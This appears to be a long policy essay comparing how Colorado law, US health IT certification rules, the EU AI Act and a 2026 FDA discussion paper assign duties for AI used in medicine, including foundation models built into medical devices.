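Even if a company used a general chatbot's output to make such a decision, the law might not cover the chatbot's developer. It excludes technology that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using it for them. Whether the law applies therefore still depends partly on what the seller says about the product.

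A cash-only clinic that does not bill electronically might be outside HIPAA. If it used a model to choose which patients to accept, it would owe them notices and explanations. But the long-term heart score is legally a device that the FDA chooses not to regulate actively. If the clinic used that score, it could argue that the score is still "subject to oversight" by the FDA and therefore exempt. If a court agreed, neither the FDA nor Colorado would enforce any duties for the score. Exempting only devices that the FDA has authorized would avoid this.

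Colorado's law also lets the company that trained the model avoid duties in several ways. A company that makes a component does not count as a developer if somebody builds the component into a covered system without the company's "actual knowledge". Developers must give deployers information about intended uses, training data and known limitations, but only for systems marketed, configured or licensed to influence such decisions. A developer does not take on this duty by learning that a deployer is using the system in some other way.

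The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a company that builds a covered product on another company's covered system to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. The August draft gives the example of an application built on third-party language models. This could help the company building the application, but only if the model's developer had to write the documentation. If the developer didn't know about the application, there may be nothing to pass on.

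### Labels for AI in health records software

Deployers need information about a tool to check it properly. For a while, a federal rule required software companies to give them some. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the federal health department that certifies electronic health records software. Certification is voluntary in principle, but hospitals rely on it to take part in certain Medicare programs. Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency* reported that certified software supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors when ONC issued the rule.

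Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 pieces of information about it. Among these, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how well it performs. Software companies also had to manage the tools' risks.

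This rule depends on how a predictive tool is supplied, not on how hospitals use it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applies when a company supplies the tool as part of certified software. A sepsis model that came with a hospital's certified records system would therefore need a label, even if no doctor ever looked at its scores. If a startup sold the same ward a similar model separately, that model would not need a label under this rule, even if the whole hospital relied on it.

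In December 2025 the government proposed to withdraw the labels. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, published in October 2026, removed 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 proposed, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still abolished the AI labels, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

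The labels are still legally required in early December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) schedules the new rule to take effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, with a few provisions following on 1 January.

The labelling requirement had been in force for less than a year when the government proposed to end it, which is little time to show a clinical benefit. The government may be right that busy doctors rarely read such labels, but they could also help others, such as the hospital staff who decide whether to switch a tool on. Those staff will still have to look for tools that could discriminate against patients, but with less information.

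### How well use works as a trigger

Use is probably the trigger that follows harm most closely. The working group at Lausanne University Hospital gives some support for this, because its members ranked seven possible uses of language models and judged some much safer than others, though the technology was broadly the same. They ranked sorting incident reports as the safest use, and a chatbot to assist with clinical decisions last for safety but first for improving the quality of care. These are the opinions of 30 people who volunteered at one hospital, not measurements of harm, but a rule based on the model alone would miss the differences they saw between uses.

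The biggest practical problem is that nobody can reliably see how people use AI. A hospital knows which tools it has bought, but it may not know that a junior doctor is typing a patient's symptoms into a public chatbot on a phone. Ong and colleagues point out that there is no way to track off-label use of medical language models, and that regulators depend on doctors to report problems voluntarily. Even a reported error can be hard to trace. If an AI scribe records an allergy the patient doesn't have and nobody notices at first, other doctors may copy it between notes until its origin is lost.

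Developers could see more by monitoring conversations, and some uses would be easy to detect. But a law that made companies search people's questions about pregnancy, depression or HIV for signs of medical use would seriously harm privacy. Restricting the model in advance would be less intrusive, though Weissman and colleagues' tests suggest that instructions alone are not enough.

A rule that depends entirely on actual use also comes too late to require testing before sale, because people can only use a product once they have it. In the 2021 rulemaking, one commenter suggested that the FDA handle unadvertised uses by collecting information about their risks after sale. The FDA declined, noting that Congress had created premarket review partly because remedies after sale do not stop people from being harmed in the first place. A fault in the bedside monitor, for example, might go unnoticed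 until a patient died without an alarm.

Hospitals also differ in how well they can check the AI they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) used a 2023 national survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to do such testing. The health department said it would consider a provider's size and resources when judging its efforts under the federal anti-discrimination rule. That is fair to a small rural hospital, but its patients may get less protection from a faulty model than patients at a larger hospital that uses the same one.

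Some of this checking would be wasteful even if every hospital could afford it. Each hospital needs to test how a model performs on its own patients, but hospitals don't all need to discover separately that the model confuses two drug names. Only the company that trained the model can fix that fault at its source, and a rule that applied only to deployers would not require the company to do so.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, argue that detailed rules would not work for AI tools that can do many different things, because one set of instructions cannot fit so many uses and risks. They doubt that two common alternatives for this variety, setting a required result or making companies pay for the harm they cause, would be enough, because both depend on monitoring and enforcement that would be very difficult. They recommend *management-based regulation*, which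 requires organizations to identify and manage their own risks, and they would apply it to both developers and users.

A hospital under such a system might have to keep a list of its AI tools, test the riskiest ones on its own patients, and record what goes wrong. A regulator could inspect those records without watching every conversation. This would suit language models better than a fixed list of permitted uses, since the hospital could add new uses as its staff found them. It would still miss the chatbot on a junior doctor's phone unless the hospital looked for it. It could also easily become mere paperwork, because a hospital can write a convincing plan without testing anything. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators would need skilled staff and ample resources to make it work. Colorado's 2024 law, which required risk management programs and impact assessments, would have partly tested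 this approach, but the state repealed it before any deployer had to comply.

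## What happens when one law uses all three triggers?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses all three triggers. An AI system can come under the Act's main safety rules because of a product's regulatory pathway or because of how the system is used. In either case, the system counts as *high-risk*, and most of the duties fall on its *provider*, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The third trigger, capability, applies to general-purpose models, whatever products they end up in, and places duties on the model developer.

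### The product route and Rule 11

Article 6(1) of the Act sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before sale. For medical devices, the third party is a *notified body*, an independent organization that a government has authorized to check devices.

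Much medical AI is software that counts as a device itself, so it meets the first condition without being a component. Whether AI inside a physical device meets that condition depends on the meaning of "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed when it amended the Act in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. In the bedside monitor, a model that decides when to sound the alarm qualifies on both grounds. A chatbot that only helps nurses find the monitor's settings would not qualify unless a wrong answer could endanger a patient.

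The second condition depends on the device's class. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes, and its Rule 11 sets the class for most software.

| Class | Software under Rule 11 |
|---|---|
| III | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment that may cause death or irreversible harm to health |
| IIb | Informs decisions that may cause serious harm to health or lead to surgery, or monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger |
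| IIa | Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors other bodily processes |
| I | All other device software |

Software in Class IIa or above needs a notified body. Manufacturers certify Class I software themselves, so it doesn't meet the second condition and isn't high-risk, at least by this route. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers this exception narrow because the vast majority of AI devices need a notified body.

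The EU rules are much stricter for the doctors' reference tool, which could avoid device regulation in the US. The tool uses a patient's own data to recommend treatments, so on the reasoning in the Snitem case it would probably be a device in the EU, and at least Class IIa, which would make it high-risk. Under Rule 11, it makes no difference whether the doctor can check the basis for a recommendation.

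The bedside monitor would probably be Class IIb, since a fall in blood oxygen can be an immediate danger.

Class I is the weak point. Under Rule 11, the class depends on the decisions that the manufacturer intends its software to inform, so a manufacturer can influence the class by how it describes the product. The AI Act then relies on that class, so a company that gets its software into Class I avoids both the notified body and the high-risk duties.

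### The use route

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk whether or not it is part of a regulated product. Most of these uses, such as hiring, education and policing, have little to do with medicine. The health-related ones include sorting emergency calls, triaging emergency patients, deciding who qualifies for public health care and pricing health insurance. A provider can avoid the category if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

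As in US device law, "use" in the Act mostly means intended use, the purpose given in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. Actual use also matters. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a hospital set up an ordinary chatbot to sort arriving emergency patients, it could have to document and test the chatbot as a manufacturer would. The outcome would be much less clear if one doctor did the same informally on a phone.

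The consumer app is a borderline case. If it tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, it is doing a kind of triage, but Annex III seems to be about the services that receive emergency patients, not people at home deciding whether to seek emergency care.

One of the Act's newest prohibitions combines use and capability more directly. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable result, if the company has no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system to make such images.

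A similar rule for health chatbots would stop sellers from relying on a disclaimer when they can foresee that customers will ask for a diagnosis. It would be harder to write than the ban on images, which are fairly easy to define, because it would have to separate dangerous medical advice from useful advice.

### The model route

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and give information to companies that build on the model. In 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines with a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The specialized medical model from the earlier calculation, at about 8.4 × 10²² operations, would fall just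 below that threshold.

The Act places heavier duties on models with *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The half-trillion-parameter model from the same calculation, at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the European threshold but not California's. Its developer would have to evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it fail, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

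The EU's threshold has the general weaknesses of any training-compute measure, but it is less rigid than California's. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the group despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of business users. This partly addresses the problem of small models that have learned from large ones, although the Commission would have to notice them first.

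The EU's definition of systemic risk is also broader than California's "catastrophic risk", because it includes serious effects on public health. A model update that disabled sepsis alarms in hundreds of hospitals might therefore count in the EU, though probably not in California. But the risk has to arise from the model's most advanced capabilities and be able to spread widely, so a single wrong dose would still fall under device law.

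### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I divides products into two lists. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which include medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment, alongside each product's own law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The EU instead has to put AI requirements into each sector's own law.

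How much of the Act reaches a Section B product depends on that sector's law. For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules. For machinery, it must make sure new rules reflect those requirements and give a consistent level of protection. The aviation wording leaves the Commission more room to depart from the Act.

Machinery was in Section A until 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. It wanted to delay the high-risk rules but keep them directly applicable to medical devices. The European Parliament went further and, in amendments of 26 March 2026, sought to abolish Section A and move every product law in it to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* explains. The Council, which represents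 the member states, wanted to keep the parallel requirements.

Negotiations failed on 28 April, according to MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association for device companies, but negotiators reached a deal about a week later. The deal moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A.

This split is hard to explain in terms of risk. The amendment's preamble refers only to the "specific nature" of machinery and its sector and to the need for simpler rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. MedTech Europe is hardly neutral, since it lobbied unsuccessfully for the same treatment, but the preamble gives no better explanation.

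### New dates and overlapping rules

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An AI tool for triaging emergency patients can fall into both groups. Its provider then follows the assessment procedure in device law, but the amendment does not expressly settle which date applies. On a literal reading, the earlier date applies because the tool is still high-risk under Annex III.

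Devices on sale before the new duties start to apply to them can stay on sale without meeting those duties until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are covered too. This makes sense for a device that never changes, but it might give a company selling an AI device a reason to delay a worthwhile update to its AI model, since a significant change would make all the duties apply at once.

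For products still in Section A, the amendment lets the Commission reduce overlap by limiting specific AI Act duties if the product's own law already gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary *delegated acts*, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. They take effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as 2 August 2028, so it is worth checking the official text.

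This mechanism could help device makers more in some areas than in others. The Medical Device Regulation already has detailed requirements for risk management and quality systems, so the Commission could plausibly find those equivalent. The regulation has no comparable requirements for a model's training data. Until the Commission acts, manufacturers have to plan for both laws in full.

### One vision model in three products

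Suppose a company trains a model that takes in images and answers in text, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Three manufacturers license it:

- One builds it into an industrial press, where it watches a camera feed and stops the press if a worker's hand comes too close.
- Another sells software that examines photos of moles and tells doctors which ones might be melanoma, a skin cancer.
- The third sells an app that reads signs, letters and packaging aloud to people with poor eyesight.

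The table assumes that machinery law requires a third party to assess the press's safety system, as it does for some safety functions that rely on machine learning.

| | Press safety system | Melanoma software | Reading app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector law | Machinery Regulation | Medical Device Regulation, Class IIa or above | Medical Device Regulation, probably Class I |
| Third-party assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
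| High-risk duties | Through machinery law | Directly, alongside device law | None |
| Start of those duties | By 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | Not applicable |
| What the model developer owes the manufacturer | General documentation | General documentation, plus a written agreement on information and technical access | General documentation |

The model developer's duties to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks are the same in all three cases, because they depend only on the model and would apply even if nobody used it in a product.

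The press and the melanoma software differ less than they appear to in the table. Both manufacturers should eventually face similar requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight, and the main difference is which law contains them. But the amendment leaves deployers' duties out of its list of the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules must reflect. The AI Act will directly require a hospital to oversee and monitor the melanoma software, but it will not require a factory to do the same for the press, although workplace safety laws still apply.

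The reading app is a device because it compensates for a disability, and it is probably Class I because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. For most of what it reads, a mistake is a nuisance, but if it misreads the dose on a box of heart medicine, the user may be unable to check and could be seriously harmed. Its maker must still show that the app meets the general requirements of device law, but no outside body checks this before sale, and the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and training data do not apply. A conventional magnifying glass belongs in Class I because it has few ways to fail, and that reason applies less well to a model that sometimes gives a wrong number with no sign of doubt.

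Supervision is also divided between the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities, which oversee high-risk devices. This remains true even if one company makes both, because the amendment that gave the AI Office exclusive power over many systems companies build on their own models left out products under Annex I. If the melanoma software began to miss cancers after a model update, a national authority could investigate the software but might need the AI Office's help to learn what had changed in the model.

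### What model developers must pass on

The Act creates two main duties to share information about a model. The older one belongs to the model route. A general-purpose model's developer must give companies that plan to build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The Act's Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system that can include it;
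- its acceptable use policy and license;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected and prepared it.

This would help the melanoma company, but probably not enough. The list doesn't specifically include, for example, error rates on medical images or how performance varies with skin color. The developer can also withhold trade secrets. Developers of open-source models don't owe this documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

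Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems. The provider and any company that supplies it with a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment added AI models to the list of components, according to Covington's blog Inside Privacy. The amendment also set fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million for breaches.

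The written agreement could cover what Annex XII leaves out, such as access for testing the model on medical images, but the melanoma company still has to negotiate it. A large model developer might offer standard terms or decide that a small device company isn't worth the trouble, and Article 25 doesn't oblige it to supply the model at all. The amendment exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A device company that downloads an open-source general-purpose model from a public website may have nobody to sign with.

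A separate rule applies if a company turns somebody else's finished AI system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk one. The original provider must then share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, all of which a device maker would want. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Much as under Colorado's law, a developer can avoid responsibility for medical uses by prohibiting them, even if it expects some customers to ignore the prohibition.

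These stronger duties will not cover the melanoma software until August 2028. They may never help the maker of the press, because Article 25 is also missing from the list of provisions that machinery law must reflect. A fault in the model could cause the press to crush somebody's hand, yet the maker would have to rely on the general documentation and whatever it could negotiate.

### The complaint about double assessment

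Industry groups argue that the AI Act makes device companies prove the same things twice. MedTech Europe says the rules for medical devices and laboratory tests are already rigorous. In its view, adding the AI Act doesn't raise safety standards and could delay patients' access to new technology.

The best-known cost estimate comes from *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital businesses. It estimates that moving machinery to Section B saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE based the figure on a 2025 report about AI standards. The figure is a maximum, and it comes from an organization that lobbied for the change. It covers machinery manufacturers and may be roughly right for device companies too, but DIGITALEUROPE gives no separate figure for them.

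The association's term "double conformity assessment" is also a little misleading. Under Article 43 of the Act, a device company follows the procedure in device law, and that assessment also covers the AI requirements. The company can include the AI risks in its existing risk management and quality systems instead of building new ones. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to combine them.

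Assessing a device against two sets of requirements at once still takes longer than assessing it against one, particularly while the technical standards are unfinished. Notified bodies that already check medical devices may assess the AI requirements for now, under certain conditions, but they must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If many of them apply late or not at all, device companies could face a queue just as the new duties begin.

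The European Union justifies *horizontal* duties, which apply across sectors, on the grounds that AI brings problems older product laws did not specifically address. The amendment's preamble lists bias, unpredictable behavior, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. For example, if the company trained the melanoma software mostly on photos of light skin, the software might miss cancers on dark skin while doing well on average. Device law requires evidence that the software is safe and performs as intended, so a careful notified body might notice the gap. The AI Act explicitly requires training and test data to adequately represent the people for whom the provider intends the system.

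Horizontal duties also spare legislators from solving the same problem separately for lifts, toys and medical devices. Their weakness is that they have to be general. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no number, so somebody who understands skin cancer has to decide how many missed melanomas are acceptable.

These arguments support common requirements more strongly than they support two parallel laws. In principle, device law could contain all the AI Act's requirements, and one set of specialists could apply them. The industry's proposal is reasonable if device law does contain them all. But legislators can lose useful duties in the transfer, as they did with machinery, where they lost the duties that bind companies and users other than the manufacturer.

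### The pending revision of the device rules

Device companies may still get the relief they wanted from the AI Act through a different law. In December 2025, a month after proposing to keep medical devices under the AI Act's direct duties, the Commission proposed revising the EU's rules for medical devices and laboratory tests. According to Taylor Wessing, the revision would make those rules the primary framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

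The revision is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. The member states' health ministers agreed their own position on 8 December 2026, according to the Cypriot news site Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, so companies cannot assume that the revision will apply before August 2028.

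TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organizations, objected on the same day. In *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomed parts of the ministers' position but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would create safety gaps. It suggested reducing checks and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Both sides have a financial interest, since TÜV-Verband's members earn money from such checks and MedTech Europe's members pay for them.

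The part of the proposal about device classes could matter as much as the part about AI. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would relax the classification rules for certain devices. As long as devices remain in Section A, moving any AI software from Class IIa to Class I would remove both the notified body's review and the AI Act's high-risk duties, unless the software also had a use listed in Annex III. Legislators could make that change without amending the AI Act.

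## Who should owe what when a foundation model is built into a medical device?

Two companies usually share control of a medical device built on a foundation model. The device sponsor answers to the FDA for the device's safety, but the model developer, which controls the model's training and updates, doesn't have to apply to the FDA for anything. EU law gives device makers some rights to information from the developer, while US law mostly leaves them to negotiate for it.

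The model may also control what a device refuses to discuss and how it formats its answers, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Suppose a hospital has a device that advises on opioid overdoses. If the model's developer makes it more cautious about drugs, the device might stop answering. If a new version writes "half a milligram" where the old one wrote "0.5 mg", conventional software that reads the answer might record the wrong dose.

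The FDA raised the problem on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as a request for early input. The paper is not draft guidance, changes no policy, and doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal authority to do what it discusses. Many companies had expected draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed several years later.

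The discussion paper also leaves open which functions count as devices. Covington calls this a threshold issue for many developers, since the FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the health care functions that now use generative AI may fall outside its focus. A company with a health chatbot can therefore learn from the paper how the FDA might test its product as a device, but not whether the FDA would treat it as one.

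### The risk grid

The FDA is considering a grid with two axes for sorting generative AI functions by risk. One axis measures how far the function directs or takes action, and has four levels:

- it gives information without directing anyone, like a cardiovascular risk score;
- it directs an action, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care;
- it acts under a clinician's supervision;
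- it acts on its own.

The other axis measures how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consulting firm that helps companies get such devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke.

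The FDA would look at the substance of an answer, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. It would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general information can end with advice to change a dose. Assessing a chatbot on whole conversations is better than assessing it on single answers, which could each seem harmless.

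*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which accounts for both the likelihood and the severity of harm. As software becomes more autonomous, fewer people can stop a wrong output from causing harm. But the grid doesn't measure how often the software is wrong. An autonomous function that rarely makes mistakes could cause less harm than an unreliable one that only provides information, so the FDA also needs evidence of performance.

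The grid would affect how much evidence a sponsor needs, but the product's pathway would still trigger the duty to provide it. According to Innolitics, the FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Use and consequences would determine how heavy the duties are. Covington finds it unclear how the grid relates to the existing device classes, or what testing the FDA would expect for each part of it.

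### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA based its proposed testing approach loosely on how doctors train and qualify. Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, just as nobody tests a medical student on every patient they might meet. The FDA would instead assess a device's *competency* in two stages. The first is *benchmarking*, which means running the device through large sets of test cases without patients. The paper lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover, and the FDA would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk.

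| Group | Elements | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies; staying within scope; expressing uncertainty | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Ignoring poor kidney function when calculating a dose |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers; similar performance across groups of patients | Changing the advice when a patient rephrases the question |
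| Agentic conduct | Planning and using other software safely | Taking an irreversible step without a human check |

Under some of these elements, a device fails if it refuses reasonable questions as well as if it goes beyond its purpose, and sending every patient to the emergency department counts as harm.

The next stage is *clinical confirmation*, which tests the device under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

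1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Run it in a hospital but hide its outputs from the staff, known as shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice could matter a lot, because Microsoft's results suggest that a good general model might easily beat a median doctor at diagnosing difficult cases and still make errors that a panel would consider unacceptable. Lenz also points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a company should set design requirements for a device with such varied outputs, even though the device's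 pass marks should come from those requirements.

Innolitics reports that the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would let its reviewers compare scores from different companies. Shared benchmarks would also save work, but their questions could end up in a model's training data. The FDA recognizes this risk with public benchmarks, and also that they can become too easy or fail to represent real patients. It would expect any judge that grades the answers, including a language model, to be independent of both the sponsor and the model developer. That would presumably rule out having a developer's model grade a device built on that same model.

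The FDA would test the final device as patients or doctors will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". This is sensible because a sponsor's own additions can greatly change a model's performance.

### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the sponsor monitors it more closely afterwards. The sponsor could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for *drift*, a gradual loss of performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

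Innolitics strongly favors the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that a company has to pay for it before the device earns anything. In 2024 it also proposed that sponsors rerun a performance test every night, so they would notice if a vendor changed the model without telling them. The firm sells its services to device companies, so its support is unsurprising, but the nightly test is a good idea because it costs little to run once the test cases exist and doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. However, it can only catch faults that the test cases cover.

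The argument is weaker as a reason to do less testing before sale. Monitoring real use finds a fault only after it has affected patients, and some mistakes are hard to see even then. If an app tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, that person may go to a hospital the company has no contact with, or die at home without anyone connecting the death to the app. Replacing some testing before sale with monitoring is reasonable for advice about poison ivy but not for advice about chest pain.

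The FDA has also said that evidence collected after a device goes on sale could make up for some uncertainty beforehand. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Its quality rules require a company to verify a device again after changing its design, but a device with generative AI might get worse without a design change.

### What a master file would contain

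A *device master file* lets a company give the FDA confidential information about something that other companies use in their devices. For example, the supplier of a plastic for implants can send the plastic's formula to the FDA without showing it to the implant makers. An implant maker that has the supplier's permission can then refer to the file in its own application.

The FDA suggests using the same system for foundation models. Innolitics lists the information the agency has in mind:

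- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data;
- known ways it fails in health care, and its benchmark results for different groups of patients;
- its safeguards against harmful outputs;
- commitments to give notice of updates;
- whether logs of its activity are available.

Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that one file from a model's developer could support many applications. If twelve sponsors used the same model, the developer could explain its training data once instead of answering twelve sets of questions.

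Filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. A file could show that a model does well on questions about kidney disease, but the FDA can judge a device's safety only for a particular purpose. If the file counted as approval, a sponsor could also skip the tests of its own device that matter most to patients.

The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Innolitics thinks a file could become a selling point, because device companies would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. This might persuade a developer that wants health care customers, but is less likely to persuade one that earns most of its money elsewhere, particularly if its lawyers worry that a list of known medical failures could help a patient who sues.

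The American College of Radiology (ACR) went further in earlier testimony to the FDA's digital health advisers, calling for mandatory, detailed documentation of a foundation model's origin and training data. That would address the weak incentive, but the FDA could require it only from the sponsor, which may not have the information.

Confidentiality creates another difficulty. The developer describes the model to the FDA in a master file that the sponsor can't see, but the sponsor has to design the tests, write the warnings and investigate complaints. If the file shows that the model often misreads handwritten notes, the FDA could question the sponsor about handwriting, but the sponsor could have chosen better tests from the start if it had known. Similarly, a developer's promise to notify the FDA of updates is of little use to sponsors unless the developer also promises to notify them. A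 short summary for sponsors, listing known failures but not trade secrets, would fix much of this.

### Why model updates don't fit change control plans

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a sponsor get the FDA's permission for certain future changes as part of its first application to sell the device. The sponsor describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If a later change falls within the plan and passes the tests, the sponsor doesn't need to submit a new application. Innolitics compares this to writing software against tests that the FDA has approved in advance. Covington traces the first plans to 2020, before Congress had expressly authorized them.

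These plans work well when the sponsor controls the change. A company that makes a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain its algorithm on data from new hospitals, provided it catches at least as many cases as before. The company knows what will change and can keep the old version if the new one fails a test.

When a developer updates a foundation model, the sponsor may not know when the model changed or how. The new version might improve the model's reasoning, alter its refusals and shorten its answers all at once, so the sponsor can't describe the change in advance. The developer may also retire the old version before the sponsor has finished testing the new one. The sponsor could then have to choose between using an untested model and switching the device off.

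A plan could still cover how the sponsor responds to an update. The sponsor might commit to keeping the device on a fixed version of the model, running an agreed set of tests on each new version, and switching only if the device passes. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes with their vendors. Without both, the sponsor might not be able to carry out the plan the FDA authorized.

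The FDA hasn't decided how strictly to treat model changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from having the manufacturer document a change in its own quality records to requiring FDA authorization first. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that a third party makes to a model.

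Some sponsors can reduce the problem through design. Innolitics describes UpDoc's device, cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Such a device might misunderstand a patient, and a model update could change how it talks to patients, but the update could not change the protocol's rules. This design may also help explain why accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device.

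A sponsor can also download an open-source model and run it on its own computers. Nobody else can then update the model, but the sponsor still may not know what data the developer used to train it.

### Products that are only partly devices

Many products combine device functions with functions that don't meet the definition of a device. An app might schedule appointments, explain what diabetes is and recommend an insulin dose, and only the dosing function may be a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, the FDA does not regulate the other functions, but it can consider how they affect the device function when it reviews that function. If a bedside monitor also handled billing, the FDA could ask whether a large billing job might delay an alarm.

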